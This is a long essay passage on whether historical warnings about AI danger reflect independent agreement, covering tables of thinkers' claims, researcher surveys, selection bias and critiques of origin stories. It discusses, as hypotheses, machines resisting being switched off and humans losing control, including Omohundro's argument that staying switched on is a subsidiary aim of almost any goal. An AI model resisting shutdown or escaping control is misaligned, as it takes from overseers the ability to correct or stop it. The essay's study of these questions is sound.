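A better test would be to train a highly capable agent on text without the stories or the arguments and see whether it still resisted being shut down. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to act as agents, yet training each one took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

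## Whether the list shows real agreement

The argument from convergence starts from the premise that many thinkers gave the same warning. A critic can dispute this without questioning whether the thinkers influenced one another. They may have warned of different things, and whoever drew up the list may have looked only for people who gave warnings.

### What each of them claimed

A full modern warning about AI combines at least six claims. For eight of the thinkers, the table shows which claims each man made, based on his main statements on the subject and not only his most famous one. "Partly" means he hinted at the claim or made a weaker version of it, and "no" means he denied it or didn't make it.

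| | Machines will surpass us | They will speed up their own improvement | They will pursue goals as stated, not as meant | Switching them off may fail | Humans could lose control or die | This is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wiener | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Lem | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
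| Vinge | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russell | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hinton | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Some of these marks are debatable. Lem thought engineers might build a machine far cleverer than themselves, but his Black Box doesn't need to be that clever. Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined, which is close to saying that the off switch would fail.

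The only claim all eight made in full is that humans could lose control or die. Making that claim is also what gets a person onto such a list, so their agreement on it is unsurprising. On the whole, the thinkers who agree most are the ones who learned from each other. Turing and Wiener, who were closer to independent than most pairs in the table, fully agree only on the claim that all eight made. Good and Bostrom fully agree on four claims, but Bostrom belongs to the tradition that Good started. The same pattern holds within each mechanism. Good, Vinge and Bostrom, the three who fully accept runaway improvement, form a line of influence. Of the four who fully accept goal misspecification, Lem had read Wiener and Russell credits Wiener.

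In 1965 Good argued that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. Few people who quote him today would accept that argument. He wanted to hurry, although he can be cited in favour of slowing down. His position doesn't contradict his remark about extermination, because a machine can be dangerous and still be less dangerous than doing without it. Someone who expected a nuclear war might reasonably take the risk of building one.

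Good changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which James Barrat describes in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival". He had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Whether a weak core is enough

A defender can reply that the eight still agree on the central point, that people could lose control of machines they build, with disastrous results. If two engineers inspect a bridge and one finds a fault in the cables while the other finds one in the foundations, they still agree that the bridge may be unsafe. Their reports are more worrying than two reports of the same rusty cable.

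The reply's logic is right, because AI danger is real if any one route to it is real. If three unrelated arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 27 per cent. If three people repeat the same argument, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

But each argument then has fewer supporters. Wiener and Good can both be counted as supporting the core argument, but only Good predicted an intelligence explosion. Lem's view counts against that prediction, since he doubted that science could keep accelerating. A writer who accepts one argument for danger and rejects another gives less cause for alarm than one who accepts the first and never considered the second.

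The shared claim is also weaker than a claim of AI danger, since everyone in Lem's story survives and some people might survive Wiener's nuclear war. A vague claim that powerful machines could do terrible harm was fairly likely from the start, so it is less impressive when several people make it. Turing, Wiener and Good do agree, but on a claim too general to give much support to any particular account of how a catastrophe would happen.

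### A list made by looking for warnings

In 2012 a reader told Muehlhauser that his timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, ignored all the smart people who were sceptical and amounted to "a cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, when the timeline ends. The reader asked in return who had criticised God before theists began promoting the notion. He thought that nobody bothers to refute an idea before it becomes popular, and that people who see things differently just voice other opinions.

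Muehlhauser was writing a history of ideas, so he could reasonably leave out people who didn't think AI was dangerous. Their absence becomes a problem when someone else uses his history to show how many people agreed.

Such a vote can be misleading. Under the invented figures used earlier, about ten of every hundred thinkers who consider the future of machines will warn of danger even if AI is harmless. A researcher who needs five names from a hundred such thinkers will therefore find them about 98 per cent of the time, even if AI is harmless. This means that the existence of at least five warnings has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, and a person who started at 5 per cent should stay there.

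This criticism applies more strongly to recent names than to early ones. Thousands of people now write about AI, and anybody can find five who hold almost any opinion. In 1951 very few people had thought hard about intelligent machines, so the concern Turing and Wiener shared is more striking. Even so, Wiener wrote in 1960 that many people had dismissed the dangers of machines, and the usual lists include none of them.

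### Samuel's refutation

Muehlhauser's question has at least one answer. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as his main example, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel argued as follows:

1. A machine has no will and does not work by magic.
2. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
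3. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore its programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.
4. So it can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

Wiener could have accepted most of this. His war machine has no will of its own and pursues exactly the victory its programmers defined, and people can put a mistake into a machine as easily as an intention. Samuel probably conceded more than he realised with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. Omohundro later argued that staying switched on is a subsidiary aim of almost any goal, so a machine could resist its owner with only the kind of intentions Samuel allowed. Samuel's refutation works much better against stories in which machines develop a will and revolt.

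Samuel had also considered something like Good's idea. Burck (1964) reports in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel expected programs that would enable one machine to design and build a more powerful one. He saw no danger in this because people would first have to show the machine how, and they would need a still greater understanding themselves to do that. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but he guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

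Samuel's main premise no longer holds. Researchers today train neural networks to do things that nobody could write instructions for, and they often can't explain how the networks do them. Building such systems didn't require Samuel's "higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding." In 1960, though, programmers wrote their programs' rules line by line, and Samuel knew more about machine learning than almost anyone.

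Samuel never changed his mind. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) described the field as neither a myth nor a threat to man. Two decades later, in comments he drafted on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. He admitted that recent progress in computer chips would have worried Wiener even more.

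In the paper under review, from about 1952, Wiener had been much calmer. He wrote that machines threaten us only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel thought this was still correct. So the two men largely agreed that people would be at fault, but disagreed about how much damage people's mistakes could do once machines carried them out.

In 1960 Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers and had an interest in calming its customers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a newspaper clipping in which IBM experts see no threat of electronic brains taking over. But Samuel was still defending the same view at Stanford in 1981, so his job at IBM can't fully explain it.

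### What the other founders said

Most of the other founders neither warned nor argued against a warning. Herbert Simon is the most interesting case because he was so confident about progress. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which he said the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that their abilities would increase rapidly. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and according to Burck, he stood by this in 1964. Near the end of the talk, he said people would have to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them intellectually, and he hoped they would understand their own minds first. He accepted that machines would soon surpass us, but did not warn that people might lose control of them.

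J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much early computer research, was calmer still. Mainly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He was more interested in the fairly long period before that, when people and computers would make the main advances together.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", advised in 1995 against giving robots human-like emotions. He thought human motives were probably very far from anything a designer would want. His advice assumes that designers can choose a machine's motives, which is reassuring if they know how to choose them well.

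A compiler can quote Minsky as an optimist or as someone warning of danger, depending on the year. In 1964 Burck described him as one of the most assiduous optimists and reported his prediction that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. In 1966 Minsky wrote that it was unreasonable to suppose we could always compete with such machines. He left open whether we could keep some sort of control over them, "assuming that we would want to", in a passage that The Harvard Crimson quoted in 1968. His 1984 afterword was an outright warning.

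The usual lists also leave out some people who warned about computers. In 1964 the psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that computers were more worrying than people because they did not think as people do. He argued that a human decision maker has many motives at once and should do the right thing even when surprised, while a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had recently written in *Science* that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide. The two men wanted people to work out more exactly what they wanted from machines before relying on them.

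These warnings are close to Wiener's and concern the misuse of rather stupid machines, so they add little support for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Burck thought the case was one-sided because it assumed people would take the worst possible course. He also took the warnings themselves as evidence that people were unlikely to overlook the danger.

### How much silence counts

In the basic example, five independent warnings raise the probability of danger from 5 to about 93 per cent. If ten other colleagues considered the matter and stayed silent, and each silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, their joint ratio is 0.78¹⁰, or about 0.08. This lowers the odds of danger from 243:19 to about even, and the probability to about 51 per cent. Twenty silent colleagues would lower it to about 8 per cent. A person who hears only the five warnings and concludes 93 per cent has calculated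 correctly but left out most of the evidence.

An explicit denial can be stronger evidence than silence. If Samuel was twice as likely to publish a refutation when the danger was not real as when it was, his article alone halves the odds that the danger is real and lowers the probability from 93 per cent to 86.

A person's silence is evidence against the danger only if they would have been more likely to speak had the danger been real. The silence of someone who never considered the question has a ratio of exactly 1. Suppose that only one in five of the ten colleagues had thought about it, and nobody knows which ones. Each colleague's silence then has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, and all ten silences together lower the probability only from 93 to 89 per cent. The warnings keep their full strength, because anyone who gave one had thought about the subject.

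People also stay silent about a danger for reasons unrelated to whether it is real. Burck noted that many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought imitating the brain was sacrilegious. Researchers facing that charge had little reason to add that their work might end in disaster. Others thought intelligent machines were too remote for their dangers to be worth discussing, so their silence is little evidence of what the machines would do.

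Simon's silence is harder to explain away. He expected rapid progress, enjoyed making bold predictions in public and had thought about what it would mean for people to come second to machines. He could still have missed the problem, since his programs worked on the goals he gave them and none was capable enough for a badly stated goal to do harm. His silence should get about the full weight of 0.78, and Licklider's should get less because Licklider thought machine dominance was so far off.

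Lists of sceptical arguments, like lists of warnings, are not fair samples. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected dozens of objections to AI danger and sorted them by the type of mistaken thinking they found in each. They say in advance that the objections are mistakes, so their collection is no fairer a sample of the arguments than Muehlhauser's timeline is of people.

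It also shows how arbitrary the division into two camps can be. They cite the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who gave a 90 per cent chance that things would go well by default. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears in a recent series of videos by insiders worried about AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that figure absurdly high. The two men were answering different questions, but someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster can evidently be placed in either camp.

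### Famine and the greenhouse effect

Some repeated alarms in history have proved wrong and others right. In 1967 William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, and the next year the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anybody did. Many scientists shared their alarm. Famines killed many people in that decade, especially in Africa and Bangladesh, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat, together with fertiliser and irrigation, roughly doubled India's wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972.

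These writers repeated Malthus's argument and his mistake of underestimating how fast harvests could grow. By 1968 people had been predicting famine on his grounds for 170 years. That history is a reason to doubt a comment at Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about technology, which suggests that concerns about AI are probably well grounded because people have had them for so long.

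The alarm about global warming, which proved right, had far less support at first. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström raised a seemingly decisive objection. His assistant passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and found that removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through, which suggested that adding more to the atmosphere would make little difference. Most experts accepted this for about half a century. Physicists then worked out that the thin upper layers of the atmosphere matter most and that extra carbon dioxide there traps more heat. In 1958 Charles Keeling began the measurements that showed the gas was accumulating, and the Earth has since warmed by more than a degree.

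Counting experts would have given the wrong answer about the greenhouse effect in 1920, and might well have about famine in 1968. Arrhenius was shown to be right because other people could measure each step of his argument, and they eventually found the mistake in the best objection to it. Ehrlich's famine argument relied on a claim about harvests that farmers were already proving wrong.

Arrhenius was in a similar position to Good. He understood the mechanism of warming better than most people who later feared it, but he expected the warming to take thousands of years and looked forward to a milder climate. Anyone who includes him in a list of early warnings about climate change should mention those views.

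Ehrlich's prediction was at least easy to check, because he named a decade. Freethink says that neither Wiener's nor Butler's prophecies came true. That would be fair to say of Good's prediction, since he expected his machine before 2000. But Wiener argued mainly about what would happen if governments let a learning machine decide on nuclear war, and no government is known to have done so. Another commenter at Pessimists Archive says that warnings without a date are hard to score, because what they predict may still happen. Such warnings can't be refuted, but the people who gave them can't claim a good record either.

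### Asking people chosen in advance

A survey can avoid much of the selection problem by choosing people before anyone knows what they think. The research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers this way in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the method. In December 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published the year before at six leading conferences and journals. It got 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

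The main question, which was close to the definition of AI danger, was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

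The previous round had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent. The median has since doubled to 10 per cent, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can produce that change. The mean rose by only about two points. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to consequences as serious as extinction.

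The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. In the 2024 round, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first round. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Researchers this inconsistent about dates probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

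Answers have also varied by region. In the 2016 round, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. This difference in timing doesn't show that either group thought the machines more dangerous, but it is a reason not to treat an average across countries as the field's single opinion.

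Nine out of ten people invited didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. If everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10 per cent, the roughly 760 people who gave 10 per cent or more would be only about 4 per cent of those invited. The true figure is very probably much higher, but the survey can't show how much higher. Portfolio also notes a possible bias the other way, since researchers at the leading companies now publish less at these conferences and so probably had fewer chances to take part.

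More selective samples give much higher numbers. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, although they answered a slightly different question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, from 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun. Their median estimate is about 20 per cent, twice the survey's, though they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". The videos featuring Nanda come from Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts. SMARTmania says Palisade admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

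Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer poll of only 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Some respondents must therefore share Good's combination of hope and alarm, and a list that sorted them into those who warned and those who didn't would misrepresent them.

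The AI Impacts surveys are evidence of a modest kind of agreement. About half of the researchers who answered in 2024 thought the danger was at least 10 per cent likely. But few can have reached that number alone, since almost all of them would have heard Hinton's and Bengio's views by then. Their 1,489 answers therefore count as far fewer independent judgments.

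## Which origin stories the record rules out

By the 2020s, almost everyone who answered a survey about AI danger had first heard of the idea from someone else. The origin stories are claims about where the idea started. A cause has to exist before the belief it produces and reach the people who hold that belief, so the record of who warned when, and whom they knew, can rule out some of these stories.

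### The movement as the source

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the clearest case for the movement story in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres used to belong to the longtermist movement, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Torres writes that the "doomer narrative" largely emerged from the rationalists and the effective altruists, and dates both groups to around 2009. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a similar history, in which AI safety originates with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

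Turing, Wiener, Good and Lem wrote about machines taking control between 1951 and 1965, before Bostrom or Yudkowsky was born, so the idea did not begin with either of them. Critics of the AI safety movement know this history. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 remark that the dominance of the machine "comes nearer and nearer" just before it describes the culture of AI safety today.

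Effective altruism is an even less likely source of the fear of AI than the rationalists. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with people in and around the movement. One interviewee recalls that it began largely as an effort to scale up existing programmes against global poverty, and many of its organisations turned to AI only in recent years. The effective altruists therefore adopted a fear that other people already had. At least one major funder did too. According to Salon, Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Tallinn later became one of the biggest backers of both movements.

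A defender of the movement story can restate it more narrowly, as a claim about who put the modern doctrine together. The narrative Torres describes has several parts: artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive soon, nobody knows how to give it the right values, and the default result is that everyone dies. No one said all of this in the 1950s or 1960s. Good came closest, but he wanted to build such machines quickly. It is fair to credit Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues with assembling the doctrine, but they drew partly on older ideas, including the claim that people could lose control of their machines.

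Another way to defend the story is to trace the movement to older origins. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, transhumanism grew out of the work of twentieth-century eugenicists, and the other ideologies are closely connected to it, so the whole bundle descends from the eugenics that Francis Galton founded in the nineteenth century. Because this history starts long before Turing, early dates can't refute it.

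But Gebru and Torres were asking why people want to build AGI, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, describes their question the same way on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and presents their answer as an account of the roots of the AI safety movement. To explain the early warnings, someone would also have to show that Turing, Wiener or Good got their worry from eugenicists. The sources those men named point to Butler, folk tales and technical work on computers.

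The TESCREAL bundle also doesn't explain who is afraid of AI. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the movement has two camps, which share a vision of a technological utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Marc Andreessen, whom Jaiswal lists among the bundle's influential figures, dismisses AI danger as religious speculation. A background shared by people who fear AGI and people who dismiss the danger may explain why they all think so much about AGI, but it can't explain why only some of them are afraid. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative, and it provides very little information about who fears AI.

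The academic literature also suggests that the belief has more than one source. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases, found 188 different items on AI and existential risk, and closely read 81 peer-reviewed papers. They are hostile to the idea that AI poses an existential risk and link its best-known proponents to longtermism, although they too count Andreessen among those proponents. Yet they describe a fragmented discussion, in which a considerable share of the papers tie the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or morally aware. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments don't need consciousness. If the researchers who make that connection had simply taken their belief from the movement, they would probably have taken its arguments too, though some may have picked up a garbled version.

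### Why the fear spread

The movement is a much better explanation of why so many people believe in AI danger now. Gebru told Truthdig that the people making the argument were fringe when she first heard it more than ten years earlier, and that many in her field laughed at Elon Musk for talking that way. Within a few years, she said, such people were at the forefront of the funding. She objects to how the belief gained power, which assumes that some people already held it before then.

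Torres traces some of the steps in a Salon article. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind, and Thiel then gave them $1.85 million. Tallinn invested in DeepMind the next year and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that sustain the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company. They date the community to the early 2000s and attribute its sudden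 prominence in part to grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation made in 2022.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from its study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Both concerns matter when counting how many people came to see AI as dangerous independently, because people who read the same book in the same kind of club and then apply to the same few funders are likely to make the same mistakes.

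The grants' contribution is hard to determine. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity of 2023 came after both the grants and ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio said they changed their minds because of the new systems' abilities.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and publications, also found that funding and research rarely coincide. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In the same data, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. A single set of donors therefore explains less of the field than it used to, although the movement may have helped persuade governments to fund it.

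### The companies

The movement story doesn't fit well with the hype story, because it depends on people believing what they say, whereas the hype story is that they say it because it sells. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, which uses the term TESCREAL as a criticism, accepts that both the doomers and those who want to speed up AI are sincere. Torres is scathing about people who fear AGI and fund it anyway, but explains their behavior without accusing them of lying. In Torres's account, many of them think somebody will build it eventually and would rather do it themselves.

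Torres's history also contradicts the claim that AI companies invented the warnings as hype. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, has written that Yudkowsky got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is even roughly right, the warnings came before the companies and helped create them. In the 1960s, when IBM was the main company selling computers, its experts were telling the public not to worry.

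The remaining claim is about how companies use the fear. As Jaiswal reports, Gebru and Torres think that treating AGI as a safety problem lets a company pose as humanity's protector while avoiding responsibility for the harm its products already do. James Lewis of CSIS adds that frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies have learned to exploit this. These are good reasons to discount what a chief executive says about extinction. If he would say it whether or not it was true, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against the danger. This objection doesn't apply to Wiener, who had no AI company to promote.

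### The end of the world

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that popular writing on AI repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. His main examples were Moravec and Kurzweil, who looked forward to a machine paradise in which people would leave their bodies behind. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to those who expect a disaster. The shared pattern has six stages:

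1. The present world is corrupt.
2. A prophet gives warning of a great change.
3. A time of suffering begins.
4. Humanity's survival is in doubt.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. Paradise follows.

In the AI version, the higher power is the researcher who works out how to give machines human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

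Early dates don't count against this story. Wiener and Good came from Jewish families and Turing from an Anglican one, and almost everyone in Europe and America has heard about the end of the world. The same is true of stories that appeal to old myths or to human psychology. If any of these stories were true, we would expect thinkers who never met to give similar warnings, so their agreement doesn't count against it. As with Brown's pollen, more cases of the same kind don't help, and only the details of a warning can distinguish the explanations.

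The details of the religious pattern fit Kurzweil much better than the people who gave warnings. In that pattern, disaster leads to paradise, and at least the chosen survive. Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die, with nothing afterwards. Thelot's six stages combine the optimists' corrupt world and paradise with the pessimists' danger, so few people on either side believe the whole sequence. Of the warnings, Good's 1959 choice between Utopia and extermination fits the scheme best, while Wiener's bankrupt bottle manufacturer and Lem's medicine against tooth decay have no place in it.

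The apocalyptic pattern is also so broad that real dangers can fit it. One of Thelot's own examples is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Fitting the pattern is therefore weak evidence that a danger is imaginary.

Thelot makes a better point by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. That record justifies some suspicion of new predictions. However, any such list would contain only failures even if some of the dangers were real, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Most of the entries are also religious, and their failure shows that scripture is a bad guide to dates but gives little reason to distrust an argument about learning machines.

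### The shadow of the bomb

Lewis's story at CSIS, which starts with nuclear war, fits the dates best. He argues that the bomb was the first invention that really could have destroyed everything, and that films then taught the public to expect the same of other science. If he is right, serious warnings about machines should begin soon after August 1945 and come from people who were thinking about the bomb.

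Early warnings about AI draw heavily on nuclear weapons and the Cold War. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to share his work with a missile researcher and referred to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His main example in 1960 was a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Good imagined an American and a Russian oracle meeting at a summit. Films matter less, at least for Turing, whose first broadcast came several months before the release of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, the earliest film Lewis mentions.

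But the electronic computer and the atomic bomb were both developed during the Second World War. People could hardly have worried seriously about thinking computers before computers existed, so we should expect a surge of warnings around 1950 even without the bomb. Butler and Čapek had already imagined machines taking over, so the bomb can at most have made an existing idea seem more urgent. Fear of AI also grew in the 1990s and 2000s, when fear of nuclear war had receded.

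Even if the bomb inspired Wiener, that would not discredit him. Lewis himself says that the nuclear threat was real. Anyone who learned from it that an invention can endanger everyone learned something true and relevant to whether another invention could do the same. The bomb would distort people's judgment only if it made them expect every new machine to threaten extinction.

Lewis thinks people do exactly that, and lists panics that came to nothing. One of his examples is an odd choice, because the warning came months before the worst pandemic in a century. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone.

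He also blames the internet and a loss of faith in democratic government after events such as the 11 September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. These may well have made people more willing to believe in disaster, but they came at least 35 years too late to explain Good's views.

### What a bad origin would prove

If one of the stories were true, a believer might learn that she fears AI only because of some accident of her life. The student in Ahmed and colleagues' example might realise that if she had joined a different club, she would now worry about biased algorithms and think talk of extinction silly. Philosophers call such accidents irrelevant influences. In the best-known case, G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that Oxford philosophers generally defended and Harvard philosophers attacked, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had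 gone to Harvard.

Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubts that this kind of discovery does much by itself to undermine a belief. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that clever people at Harvard heard the arguments and disagreed, which Cohen could have known without tracing his own biography. Likewise, the student's problem is that well-informed people belong to the other club, and how they came to join it is mostly irrelevant.

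White also distinguishes between arguing that we shouldn't treat someone's belief in a claim as evidence for it and arguing that the believer should give it up. The first is much easier to show. If the student joined her club for the free pizza and took on its opinions, an outsider should not count her as another witness. But she may since have read the arguments carefully, in which case she has reasons for those opinions that don't depend on why she joined.

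Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives a rule for the second task, which is that a person should lose confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. The rule doesn't require independent proof that she is right. Nobody could give such proof for their most basic beliefs, so requiring it would leave us doubting almost everything.

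Under Vavova's rule, it matters which fact about her past the student discovers. Learning that she would have believed something else in another club gives her little reason to think that this club is the mistaken one. She has a good reason if she learns that her club recommends only books on one side and stops inviting members who raise doubts, because a group like that would have convinced her whether or not it was right. Discovering the monoculture that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns of would give the same kind of reason, though a risk of monoculture is weaker evidence than a proven one. The rule applies equally to an engineer whose shares will be worth more if he isn't worried.

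A eugenic ancestry is morally bad, but by this rule it is not necessarily a reason to think that AI is safe. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also did pioneering work on statistical correlation and asked Tylor an excellent question about counting related cultures as separate cases. To debunk AI danger through its ancestry, a critic would have to show that the argument still depends on an error the eugenicists made. Gebru and Torres come closest to this when they trace the movement's preoccupation with IQ to eugenics. Good's argument does assume that machines can be better or worse at designing machines, but it doesn't depend on IQ tests measuring anything.

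Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, is also sceptical that a belief's history can show it to be unjustified. She thinks such histories often reveal instead what a belief does in the world and whom it serves. This is probably the best way to read the critics of the AI safety movement. *Whose Safety?* complains that companies design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the public, and that harms to Black people play no part in the rules for when a company must act. Thelot asks who gets to be saved. These criticisms could be fair even if AI might kill everyone and Wiener was the first to say so. They concern what people do with the belief, and someone could accept all of them without becoming any less worried about AI.

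### Whether arguments replace their authors

Yudkowsky would say that all this attention to who believed what is mostly unnecessary. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 post, he imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it is sensible to believe the geologist. We do so because experts tend to believe things for which there are good arguments, and good arguments tend to have true conclusions. The expert's opinion is therefore connected to the truth only through the arguments. Once we have the arguments in front of us, the opinion has nothing left to add:

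Pr(D | argument, author) = Pr(D | argument)

Here D is AI danger, as before. If the principle holds, neither Turing's fame nor a disreputable origin affects the strength of the argument about machines taking control. The argument from convergence and the origin stories would then both be irrelevant.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, discusses AI largely on these terms. In a 2025 critique of the idea of AGI, he argues that believers in the danger wrongly credit machines with goals and a wish to survive, and assume that superior intelligence would bring almost unlimited power over the physical world and social institutions. The first objection is weak against Omohundro, who derives self-preservation from whatever task people give the machine. The second is a serious problem for anyone who expects a computer to exterminate humanity through intelligence alone, but less so for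 Wiener, in whose scenario governments give the machine its weapons. Readers can assess both objections without knowing who first feared AI.

However, Yudkowsky admits that authority always keeps some weight. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against an argument, so if she still believes it, there probably isn't much. Some steps in an argument also depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself.

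For most readers the remaining weight is substantial. Yudkowsky's equation assumes that the reader can judge how good the argument is, and people vary greatly in this ability. In the earlier example, where all the thinkers look at the same considerations, a reader who can see for herself that the considerations are alarming raises her probability from 5 to 21 per cent, and no witness can move it further.

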